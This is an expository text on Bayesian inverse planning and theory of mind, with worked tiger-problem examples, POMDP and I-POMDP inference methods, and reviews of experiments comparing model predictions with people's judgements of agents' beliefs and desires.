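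The third step is simple when the agent's position determines what it sees. When percepts are noisy and the observer cannot see them, each candidate belief can lead to several new ones at every step, and the observer has to sum over all the possibilities. An agent that listens for the tiger n times could have heard 2ⁿ different sequences. Its belief depends only on the difference between the number of left and right sounds, so these sequences lead to just n + 1 different beliefs, but most problems do not simplify this much.

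In the second step, the observer has to keep alpha vectors for every first action, including inferior ones. With two steps left in the tiger problem, the five plans that survive ordinary pruning all begin with listening, so an observer with only those plans could not interpret an agent that opened a door first.

The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues builds a separate set for each first action before pooling them, so the observer can keep the separate sets. They warn that these can be exponentially larger than the pooled set, though this seems rare in practice.

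The other option is to rebuild the missing values by looking one step ahead:

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | a, b) V(b′)

V(b′) is the best value at the belief that follows action a and percept o. Because the model assumes that the agent will plan well after any action, even a mistaken one, the pruned vectors for the remaining steps are enough to compute V. In the tiger problem with two steps left and b = 0.8, opening the right door has an expected reward of −12, and the agent then listens for a reward of −1, so opening the door is worth −13. Listening first is worth 2.51. The 2011 model used this lookahead. Lookahead saves memory, but the observer has to update the belief for every action and percept each time.

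### What an opened door reveals

Suppose the observer knows that the tiger is on the left but cannot hear what the agent hears. The agent has two moves, which it uses to listen and then open the right door. The observer knows the agent's rewards, takes β to be 0.5, and thinks it equally likely that the agent initially assigned a probability of 0.5 or 0.8 to the tiger being on the left.

The first move hardly helps, since either agent would listen first with probability above 0.999. The second move depends on what the agent heard.

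| Starting belief | Sound | Probability of the sound | New belief | Probability of opening right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | left | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | right | 0.15 | 0.150 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | left | 0.85 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.15 | 0.414 | almost 0 |

In the first row, where the belief is 0.85, opening right is worth −6.5, listening is worth −1 and opening left is worth −83.5. The softmax probability of opening right is therefore e^(−3.25) / (e^(−3.25) + e^(−0.5)), or 0.060, omitting the term for opening left because it is too small to matter.

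The likelihood of the agent's actions is 0.85 × 0.060 = 0.051 if its starting belief was 0.5, and 0.85 × 0.960 = 0.816 if it was 0.8. The observer should therefore give the starting belief of 0.8 a probability of 0.816 / (0.816 + 0.051), or about 0.94. The observer's average estimate of the starting belief, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.78.

The observer should use 0.85 rather than 0.71 as the probability that the agent hears the tiger on the left, because the sound depends on where the tiger is and this observer knows it is on the left. The 0.71 is what an agent that starts with a belief of 0.8 in "left" would itself expect. The observer uses the agent's belief to predict its actions but not its percepts, which depend on the true state.

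The observer has also learned what the agent heard, because neither agent would open the right door after a sound on the right. If the agent had listened again on its last move, the observer's probability that it started with a belief of 0.8 would have dropped to 0.16. The probability that it heard a sound on the right would have risen from 0.15 to 0.26, because a misleading sound could make a confident agent listen again.

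Now suppose the observer does not know where the tiger is and gives each side probability 0.5. A sound on the left has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, and the agent opens the right-hand door only after hearing a sound on the left. Seeing the agent open that door therefore raises the observer's probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, the same as if the observer had heard the sound.

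Baker and colleagues used this kind of inference in their second 2017 experiment, where the observer cannot see any of three food carts. The agent prefers Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts can each be open or closed, so the six possible arrangements of the carts give 24 possible worlds. In one scene the agent sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to the north. If the north cart were Afghani, the agent would have stopped there or, if it was closed, would have had no reason to come back. If it were Colombian, the agent would have checked the east cart before settling for it. So the north cart must be Burmese, and the agent must have found the Afghani cart closed in the west. The model reaches the same answer by computing how likely the path is in each world, averaged over the beliefs the agent might have started with.

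### Choosing the prior

Baker and colleagues used nearly uniform priors over beliefs and desires, and assumed that desires stay the same throughout an episode while beliefs can change. Uniform priors are a reasonable default for an unfamiliar agent, but a short path may not provide enough evidence to outweigh a different prior. If the observer thought that nine in ten agents start at 0.5, seeing an agent open the right door would raise the probability that it started at 0.8 to only 0.64.

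The posterior also depends on which candidates the observer considers. Suppose the observer adds a third starting belief, 0.99, with the same prior as the other two. An agent this confident gains nothing on average by listening first, so it would do so only half the time. The first move is now informative, and the posterior becomes 0.04 for 0.5, 0.60 for 0.8 and 0.36 for 0.99. If 0.5 had been the only candidate, the observer would have stayed certain of it, even though the agent's behaviour has a probability of only 0.051 under that belief. The posterior doesn't show whether every candidate fits poorly, so it helps to check the likelihoods before normalising.

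The observer's prior can also link the agent's beliefs to the state of the world. The observer who reached 0.85 assumed that the agent's starting belief was unrelated to the tiger's position. An observer who thinks that agents have good grounds for their beliefs, so that those who start at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, should trust the agent more. With the two original candidates, this observer starts with a probability of 0.65 that the tiger is on the left and reaches 0.95 after seeing the door open. The independent prior suits an experiment that assigns beliefs at random, but it seems too sceptical an assumption for everyday life, where people usually have reasons for what they expect.

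Priors over goals can depend on the layout of the scene. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) assigns higher prior probability to goals that are easier to reach from the agent's starting point. This assumption is plausible for someone picking up one of several similar objects, but it could mislead an observer about someone who has crossed town for one particular shop.

### Running and retrospective inference

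A running inference about what the agent believed at a given moment uses only the path up to that moment, while a retrospective inference uses the whole path. The two can give different results.

When the woman walks past the sandwich shop, the observer assigns probability 0.71 to the hopeful starting belief. Suppose the observer knows the noodle shop is open that day, and the woman looks at it but still goes back for a sandwich. A noodle lover would do this with probability 0.007 and a sandwich lover with probability 0.95, so the probability that she prefers noodles falls from 0.82 to 0.03. The probability of the hopeful starting belief also falls, from 0.71 to 0.51, because the observer no longer needs it to explain the walk, which now looks like a small mistake by someone who wanted a sandwich all along.

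The 2011 model computes μ(b_t, R | x₁, …, x_T), where b_t is the agent's belief at step t and the x's are its positions up to some later step T. It works much like the forward-backward algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden states. A forward pass computes how well each hypothesis explains the path up to step t, and a backward pass computes how likely the rest of the path is if that hypothesis is true at step t. Multiplying the two and normalising gives the retrospective answer. An observer who knows what the agent saw can take a shortcut by labelling each hypothesis with its starting belief and carrying the label to the end. Experimenters need to decide whether they are asking about the agent's current belief or an earlier one. Baker and colleagues had people judge what the agent believed before it set out, so a running estimate of its current belief would have been the wrong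 prediction to compare with people's answers.

### Sampling when there are too many hypotheses

An observer can list every candidate reward function when there are three trucks, but ten trucks with seven possible rewards each would give about 282 million. Sampling avoids the full list, and it also helps when the observer misses some of what the agent did.

*Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, by Ramírez and Geffner, considers an observer who sees only some of the agent's actions and none of its percepts. The observer knows the agent's POMDP, including its starting belief, except for the goal. For each possible goal, the program simulates many complete runs of a softmax agent. It estimates the likelihood of the observations under that goal as the share of runs that contain the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between.

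In one example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. He overlooks an item in an open drawer one time in five. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The observer's posterior probabilities are then 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. Someone looking for B would be unlikely to start with drawer 1, and a second look there makes sense for a searcher who knows he might have missed something.

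Counting matching runs is simple, but it wastes most of the runs when the observed behaviour is unlikely. A tiger agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 listens and then opens the right door in about 5% of runs, so 100 simulations would contain five examples, give or take two. A longer sequence of actions might not appear in any of them.

A *particle filter* avoids some of this waste by using each action as it arrives. Each particle is a complete hypothesis about the agent and has a weight. In the tiger example, the observer could create 1,000 particles, half starting at 0.5 and half at 0.8, and draw a random sound for each. About 425 in each half would draw a sound on the left. The observer then weights each particle by the probability that an agent matching it would open the door on the right. The total weights are about 25.5 for the first half and 408 for the second, so the second half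 has 408 / 433.5 of the weight, which is again 0.94. Over a long path, most of the weight ends up on a few particles, so the filter *resamples*, copying high-weight particles and dropping low-weight ones. Once no particle has a particular goal, the filter cannot recover that goal without some extra step, even if later actions strongly suggest it.

With both kinds of sampling, the observer would still have to solve a planning problem for every goal before the agent's first move. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the agent doesn't plan that far ahead either. The agent sees the state of the world, so the method infers goals and plans but not beliefs.

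When this agent has no plan for its current state, it draws a random search budget, the maximum number of states it will consider. It then runs a noisy version of A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising routes first. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found, and it searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. Its mistakes therefore come from planning too little or searching badly, whereas a softmax agent plans well but makes random errors when it acts.

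The inference algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search* (SIPS), is a particle filter in which every particle holds a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS:

1. extends only those plans that have run out or that do not cover the current state;
2. weights each particle by how well its predicted state matches the observed one;
3. resamples if too few particles hold most of the weight, and then tries changes to the particles that remain.

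One of these changes proposes a new goal, favouring those close to the agent's current state, and can bring back a goal that the filter had dropped. Another makes a new plan from around the point where the predicted path diverged from the observed one. An acceptance rule corrects for the bias that these targeted proposals would otherwise introduce.

This difference in how the models explain mistakes matters when an agent backtracks or fails. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to a blue gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but SIPS still infers that it wanted the blue one. In another maze, the agent turns back to fetch a second key that it needs for the blue gem. A softmax model still favours the yellow gem, because it treats mistakes as random slips, which make it fairly likely that an agent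 will undo its last few steps.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a softmax policy for every goal in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Problem | Goals | States | SIPS | Policies in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67, 2.6 s | 0.92, 0.2 s |
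| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74, 0.9 s | 0.33, 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91, 4.2 s | 0.56, 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87, 28 s | 0.05, 1,069 s |

On the small taxi problem, computing policies in advance was faster and more accurate than SIPS. On two of the larger problems, it did no better than guessing, mainly because the computation had not converged. A version that knew in advance which states the agent would visit was more accurate than SIPS on all four problems, so the advantage of SIPS comes from choosing where to direct computation. The comparison also somewhat favours SIPS, because many of the test paths came from the same agent model that SIPS assumes. On paths made by five people, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time with the blocks.

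SIPS needs a fixed list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this requirement by generating possible goals from the scene, which the particle filter then tests against the agent's actions. For instance, if the block for "i" starts out on top of the one for "n", the observer might consider the word "pink". Inferring beliefs as well would require each particle to include the agent's belief and percepts. Each new search would also have to plan from a belief instead of a known state, which is much harder.

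### The observer as a level-1 agent

The observer's own problem looks like a POMDP whose hidden state includes another mind. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, call this an *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP). For an agent i that shares the world with an agent j, it is a tuple (IS_i, A, T_i, Ω_i, O_i, R_i). The transitions, percepts and rewards do the same work as in a POMDP, and two parts are different:

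- IS_i = S × M_j is the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a state of the world with a model of j.
- A = A_i × A_j is the set of joint actions, because what happens next can depend on what both agents do.

A model of j can be simple, such as a fixed probability for each action. It can also be *intentional*, meaning that it consists of a belief and the rest of a POMDP, which i uses to work out what a rational agent with that belief would do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that i cannot directly perceive or change j's model, so i can alter j's beliefs only by doing something that changes what j perceives.

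To update its belief, agent i considers each interactive state and predicts agent j's action from the model of j in that state. It then predicts how the world will change, what j will perceive and how j's belief will change in response, and weights the result by how probable it makes i's own percept. The BToM procedure does the same for an observer who doesn't act.

Beliefs about beliefs could go on forever, and an agent with infinitely nested beliefs could only ever approximate its best action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the nesting up from the bottom:

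- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the state of the world. It is an ordinary POMDP agent, and it treats anything that others do as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and about models of the other agent up to level 1, and so on.

The woman looking for lunch has beliefs about the shops but not about the onlooker, so she is a level-0 agent. The onlooker has beliefs about both the shops and her beliefs, which makes the BToM observer a level-1 agent, as Baker and colleagues point out. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) illustrates the difference with the tiger problem. A level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely the other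 agent is to hold each possible level-0 belief. The observer who considered only 0.5 and 0.8 was using a two-point approximation to such a curve.

The general framework differs from BToM in two ways that change these probabilities. First, an I-POMDP agent may not see what the other agent does. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-agent version of the tiger problem, each agent hears creaks that identify the other's action with 90% accuracy. If the observer in the earlier example had heard a creak from the right instead of seeing the door open, the probability of a starting belief of 0.8 would have been 0.89 instead of 0.94. Second, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents never make mistakes, so an action that is not optimal has probability 0. Under that rule, seeing the door open would rule out a starting belief of 0.5.

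Each extra level of nested reasoning multiplies the computation. If an agent considers M models at every level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, so with ten models per level, it takes about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes the circular dependency behind this growth. To infer what another agent believes, an agent has to simulate that agent's planning, and to plan well it has to simulate how its own actions will change the other's beliefs. An agent that wants a level-1 observer to recognise its goal needs a model of that observer, so it has to plan at level 2.

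## How well the model predicts human judgements

Researchers test whether people reason by inverse planning by measuring how closely people's judgements of an agent match the model's. A good fit is evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show that their conclusions are accurate. The main experiments can't test accuracy because the agent is a shape on a screen and has no mental states.

### Food trucks behind a building

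The central test is the 2017 study by Baker and colleagues. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of a student (the agent) leaving an office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. Participants could see both spots, and the display marked what the student could see. They rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

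In one scene, the student walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck. The model predicted these judgements, although the Mexican truck never appears. It also predicted subtler responses when the animation stopped as the student paused at the corner. If there was a truck in the far spot, people took the pause as a weak sign that he did not want it. If the spot was empty, they inferred nothing from the pause about which truck he had hoped for.

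Baker and colleagues varied the buildings, trucks, starting points and paths to make 78 scenarios, and analysed 73. In the other five, the student took a longer route to the far spot than he needed to, which no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could justify. Leaving these out is reasonable for a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but the main results don't cover behaviour that looks irrational.

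The 2011 paper by Baker and colleagues had already reported that the model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Most of the model's largest errors came from the five irrational scenarios. The paper used only the 54 scenarios in which the student reached a truck, because many participants found the interrupted ones confusing. Both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants from MIT, six women and eleven men, one of whom misunderstood the instructions. They probably analyse the same experiment, so the 2011 numbers shouldn't count as an independent replication.

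### Carts the observer cannot see

The second 2017 experiment used three hidden food carts and an agent who likes Afghani food best and Colombian least. The 176 participants, recruited online, saw 19 paths and rated how likely each of the six cart arrangements was for each path, for a total of 114 judgements per person.

Suppose the agent sees the north cart, walks to the west one and eats there. Suppose also that it never makes mistakes, is equally likely to try west or east first, and faces a 0.5 chance that each of the two better carts is open. Three arrangements can explain the path:

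- The Afghani cart is in the west and open, with the Burmese cart in the north. This needs one cart to be open, so it has weight 0.5.
- The Afghani cart is in the west and open, with the Colombian cart in the north. This also has weight 0.5.
- The Afghani cart is in the north but closed, and the Burmese cart is in the west and open. This has weight 0.25.

Dividing by the total gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The Afghani cart is probably in the west, with a smaller chance that it is in the north and closed. Participants' judgements and the full model's predictions both agreed qualitatively with this conclusion. Both became less certain when the agent then checked the east and returned to the west, because several arrangements could explain the extra reversal.

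This experiment is a good test of whether the model generalises, because Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for inferences about the world. The experiment does not test inferences about desires, because participants already knew what the agent wanted.

### Rival models

A high correlation is more informative if simpler models do worse. Baker and colleagues compared BToM with two *lesioned* versions, each missing one part, and with a rule based on movement alone.

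Like the 2009 models, *TrueBelief* assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world, so it cannot explain why the student went to look behind the building.

*NoCost* gives the agent no penalty for walking, so a detour is weaker evidence that the agent hoped to find something. In the lunch scene, the observer who considered two preferences and two starting beliefs gave a probability of 0.82 that the woman preferred noodles and 0.71 that she had started with the more hopeful belief. Without a penalty for walking, a woman who preferred sandwiches would lose nothing by looking round the corner and coming back, so she would walk on half the time. The two probabilities would then fall to 0.62 and 0.55.

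*MotionHeuristic* predicts each rating from how the agent moves towards or away from the possible goals, plus a baseline for each answer, without modelling the agent's beliefs, desires or planning. Baker and colleagues fitted 10 weights for the first experiment and a separate set of 48 for the second.

The table gives each model's median correlation with people's average ratings over 100,000 random splits of the scenarios. In each split, the researchers chose the model's parameters using one part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

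| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The lesioned models do moderately well on desires, because agents usually end up at things they like, but they fail almost completely on beliefs. The 2011 paper included another lesioned model, *NoObs*, in which the agent never updates its initial belief. That model reached 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. It could explain why a student turned round only by assuming that he held a very implausible belief from the start.

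The rival models' scores for the hidden carts are imprecise because there were only 19 paths. The heuristic's 95% interval, for example, runs from 0.10 to 0.83. Still, the rivals' intervals all lie below 0.86, the lower end of BToM's interval.

### Weighing the fit

The heuristic's correlation of 0.77 for beliefs is the result in the table that most challenges BToM. Belief attribution distinguishes BToM from earlier models, yet in the first experiment a weighted sum of movements predicted it just as well. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic is badly calibrated. Its predictions fall mostly into two clusters that line up with the data but vary little within each cluster, and a correlation can be high even when predictions have the wrong spread. They also point out that the heuristic did worst of all on desires and needed new weights for each experiment. These points are fair, and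 the results with hidden carts support them. Still, the case for BToM on beliefs depends on its good performance across all three columns, and the failure of this heuristic doesn't rule out a better one.

The 0.91 correlation between the model's predictions and people's desire ratings also rests on fewer distinct cases than the number of scenarios suggests. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, according to whether the far spot held a truck and whether the student went straight to the near truck, stopped at the corner, turned back or carried on. When Baker and colleagues controlled for scenario type, the correlation fell to 0.066, with an interval that includes zero.

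A model's predictions can correlate strongly with people's ratings overall even if the model gets the order wrong within each type of scenario. Suppose people rate a truck 2.2 and 1.8 in two scenarios of one type, and 6.2 and 5.8 in two scenarios of another. A model that predicts 1.8, 2.2, 5.8 and 6.2 reverses the order within both types, but its overall correlation is 0.98.

Baker and colleagues answer that there was little to explain within each type, because small changes in the layout hardly affected people's desire ratings. The model also predicted about three times as much variance within types for beliefs as for desires. For beliefs, the correlation after controlling for type was 0.28, which is modest but clearly above zero. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the model matches people's judgements about desires across seven kinds of situation, and much weaker evidence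 that it matches them on finer differences.

Baker and colleagues chose β to fit the ratings, using 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. This probably did not inflate the results much, because β is a single number and the researchers tested each choice on other scenarios. But fitting β may have reduced some of the difference between the model's confidence and people's, so its values don't independently measure how often people expect others to make mistakes.

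The correlations also use ratings averaged over participants, so they cannot show whether each person gave graded ratings like the model's or more extreme ones that produced a graded average.

A close fit does not show how people reach their answers, and Baker and colleagues leave that question open. They solved the agent's planning problem with a grid method in one experiment and a point-based method in the other, but this doesn't imply that the participants switched methods too. They suggest that a neural network trained to infer mental states directly from actions could speed up routine inferences. If the network's answers were close enough to BToM's, these experiments could not distinguish it from a person who does the full calculation.

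Standard tests give the model the agent's options and their costs, but in everyday life the observer has to work out what else the agent could have done, as Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*. Their six preregistered experiments, with 1,554 participants in total, used short stories about pairs of people, such as two people who bite from the same burrito when they could have fetched a knife. A language model proposed the alternatives and scored their features, and an inverse-planning model used these to make its inferences. In the inverse-planning model, closeness between the two people lowers the discomfort of sharing. Chen and colleagues report that this model captures people's inferences about desires, physical surroundings and relationships. This is useful evidence that inverse planning works outside a grid, but the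 experiments did not test inferences about beliefs.

### Choosing whether to watch

Observers in the food-truck studies only had to watch and give ratings. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a treasure-hunt game for a more demanding test of whether people use such inferences when they have to give something up to watch.

The participant (the observer) has to reach a particular treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To pass a barrier, they need an amulet of the same colour, which only one of the wizards of that colour has. The participant does not know which wizard has it, but the agent, a computer-controlled player, does. The agent is trying to reach its own chest, and the participant does not know which one that is. At each step, the participant can pay a little to watch the agent move once, or pay more to move themselves.

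The 2025 model estimates how much the agent's future path would help the observer, averaged over the agent's possible goals, and compares this with the effort of searching alone. Of the three rival models, one never infers the agent's goal and assumes the agent wants the same chest as the observer. Another infers goals but keeps watching whenever it expects to learn anything, however much effort that takes. The simplest watches until the agent reaches a wizard or stops.

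Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people and excluded 16 with negative final scores. Each played 10 of 54 versions of the game. The full model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.83, similar to the correlation of 0.80 between one half of the participants and the other. The alternative models fitted the data poorly.

On one map, people watched for 2.86 steps on average, because the agent's turn at the third step revealed which wizard it was heading for. With two more wizards on the map, the same path stayed ambiguous for longer and people watched for 7.0 steps. On another map, the observer needed a red amulet but the agent's path could reveal only the blue one, and most people did not watch at all.

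Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, extended the game to four experiments with 321 recruits, of whom 298 remained after exclusions. Watching cost 1 point per step, moving cost 3 and asking a wizard cost 5. The observer's expected cost of watching an agent is

Σ_i p_i × (T_i + C_i)

Each i is a hypothesis about the agent's goal and beliefs, and p_i is its probability given the agent's moves so far. T_i is how many more steps the observer would have to watch to identify the right wizard or discover that the hypothesis is wrong, and C_i is the cost of the observer's own plan after that. The model watches if this total is below the cost of searching now.

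Suppose one wizard is 2 steps from the observer, a second is 6 steps beyond the first, and the chest is 5 steps from each. If the observer knew which wizard to visit, the trip would cost 26 points for the near one or 44 for the far one, an average of 35. If the observer could find out by watching the agent for 4 steps, the expected total would be 39. The model puts the cost of searching at 49, so it chooses to watch. If the agent were so far away that watching took 15 steps, the total would be 50 and the model would choose to search.

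The 49 is the total for visiting both wizards, since the published formula adds up the visits to every remaining candidate. But half the time the near wizard would have the amulet, and the total would be only 26. The true average is 37.5, so the formula makes watching look better than it is. In this example, searching is slightly better than watching for 4 steps.

The table shows how well each model's predicted watching time correlated with people's. Where there were two agents, it gives a separate correlation for each agent.

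| Experiment | Full model | No inference about goals or beliefs | No weighing of costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, one chest | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| One expert, three chests | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Two experts, three chests | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.25 |
| Expert and novice, three chests | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.24, −0.41 |

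In the last experiment, the novice did not know which wizard had the amulet and tried the nearest one first. The game no longer announced whether a wizard had handed anything over, so participants had to infer this from where the novice went next. When there were few wizards and the novice was close to one, participants chose to watch the novice, whose next move would be informative. A simple rule of trusting experts would not predict that choice. When there were many wizards, one failed attempt ruled out little, and participants switched to the expert.

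Ying and colleagues also measured absolute agreement, using Lin's concordance coefficient. If a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 steps of watching and people watch for 4, 8 and 12, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.36. Across all four experiments, the full model's concordance was 0.89, and no alternative model exceeded 0.21.

Ying and colleagues did not tune the 2026 model to the data from its four experiments. They set β to 0.5 in advance, took the costs from the game, and kept every setting the same throughout. This makes the model's fit more impressive than a similar correlation from a tuned model. They had already seen people play a similar game in 2025, though, so they designed the model with some knowledge of how people play.

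People watched more than the model predicted in all four experiments, often glancing at an agent that the model ignored. Ying and colleagues suggest that participants were hedging, were curious or did not fully trust their own reading of the agent. The gap would probably be larger if the model averaged its search costs properly, since it would then watch less. All four models were good at predicting the total cost of completing a map, so the evidence for the full model comes from how people divided their effort between watching and moving.

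### Traces of an agent nobody saw

People can also infer goals when they see no actions at all. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger), participants saw a plan of a room with up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and a pile of cookie crumbs. They judged which door someone had used and which goal that person was heading for.

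The model simulates the routes that an efficient agent might have taken from each door to each goal. It assumes that the agent was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any step, so a path of n steps through the square where they were found leaves crumbs there with probability 1/n. Suppose there is one door. Every shortest route to goal A has 5 steps and passes through that square, while the shortest routes to goal B have 10 steps and half of them pass through it. The likelihoods are 1/5 for A and 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 for B. With equal priors, the observer should give A a probability of 0.8.

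This model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average judgements of 40 participants across 23 rooms. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had set its parameters before collecting any data. They also trained a regression on participants' answers, using the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals. For rooms left out of the training data, the regression's predictions correlated with judgements at only 0.49.

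Another 40 people drew the path they thought the agent had taken. The share of drawn paths that started at each door or ended at each goal correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings. The drawings give some evidence about how people do the task, which the food-truck ratings could not. Lopez-Brau and colleagues argue that people sampled paths in proportion to their probability. However, each person drew only one path per room, so the same spread could arise if everyone drew their best guess and those guesses differed.

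In a third experiment, also with 40 people, two piles of crumbs could have come from one agent or two. The model's correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.76, with a wide interval of 0.43 to 0.91, while the regression's was 0.19. People and the model disagreed most when one answer was only moderately more likely than the other. In those cases, the observer has to compare many possible pairs of paths.

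In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues added sound to the visual evidence. Their 90 participants judged which of two people had taken a snack or watched television, based on the state of the rooms afterwards, a recording of footsteps and doors, or both. A model that simulated each person's possible routes correlated with participants' accuracy at 0.87 overall, 0.96 with visual evidence alone and 0.79 with sound alone. In one scene, crumbs lay near one person's room, but the recording had too many footsteps for a direct walk back there. Participants who had both kinds of evidence mostly ignored the footsteps and blamed the person whose room was nearest the crumbs.

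The cookie-crumb model assumes that the agent knows the room perfectly and walks straight to its goal, so it cannot infer that the agent was searching or had a false belief. Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose replacing this agent with one that has only partial knowledge, as in BToM. Crumbs in an otherwise empty corner might then show that someone had gone there to look.

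## When different minds explain the same actions

The observer in the tiger example knew that the agent would lose 100 by opening the wrong door. Without that knowledge, the observer could infer much less about the agent's beliefs from seeing it listen and then open the right-hand door. Suppose there are two possible agents, with β still at 0.5 and the tiger still on the left. The confident agent starts out thinking the tiger is probably on the left and would lose a lot by opening the wrong door. The bold agent starts with no idea where the tiger is but would lose much less.

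| | Confident agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Loss from meeting the tiger | 100 | 20 |
| Belief after a sound on the left | 0.958 | 0.850 |
| Value of then opening right | 5.35 | 5.50 |
| Probability of "listen, then open right" | 0.816 | 0.810 |

The confident agent is surer of the door, but the bold agent has less at stake, so they are almost equally likely to take these two actions. An observer who thought the agents equally likely beforehand should give the confident one a probability of 0.502 after seeing the actions. Many other agents also fit what the observer saw. For example, an agent that started with a belief of 0.61 and feared a loss of 36 would take the same two actions with probability 0.81.

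People seem to notice this kind of ambiguity. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, asked 31 people to explain why someone ate at one doughnut shop when another was closer to his starting point. Some wrote that he didn't know the closer shop was open, and some that he liked the one he chose better. Others thought he had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. A Bayesian model that allowed for false beliefs and temptation produced the same three leading explanations.

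### What can separate belief from desire

*A different situation* can help a lot. Suppose each agent begins a new episode with the same beliefs it started with before, but this time the tiger is on the right.

| Actions | Tiger left: confident | Tiger left: bold | Tiger right: confident | Tiger right: bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| listen, open right | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| listen, listen | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.856 | 0.037 |
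| listen, open left | almost 0 | 0.143 | almost 0 | 0.810 |
| open a door at once | almost 0 | 0.010 | almost 0 | 0.010 |

The agent now usually hears the tiger on the right. This leaves the confident agent unsure, so it listens again, while the bold agent opens the left-hand door. Seeing the agent listen again therefore favours the confident agent by 23 to 1, and seeing it open the left-hand door almost rules out the confident agent.

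A longer record helps only if it contains behaviour that differs between the candidates. Ten episodes of "listen, then open right" would move the observer's belief from 0.50 to just 0.52. But when the tiger is on the left, the bold agent sometimes mishears and opens the left-hand door. The probability that it would do so at least once in ten such episodes is 0.79.

When the payoffs are known, only the beliefs have to be inferred from the actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an analysis of professional tennis players' serves. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

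Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities. This is risky when the agent's beliefs may be wrong. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, an observer who makes this assumption must conclude that the agent is bold, even when it is the confident one.

A better prior helps only if the observer already has good reason to think one kind of agent is more common, because the first episode barely changes the odds.

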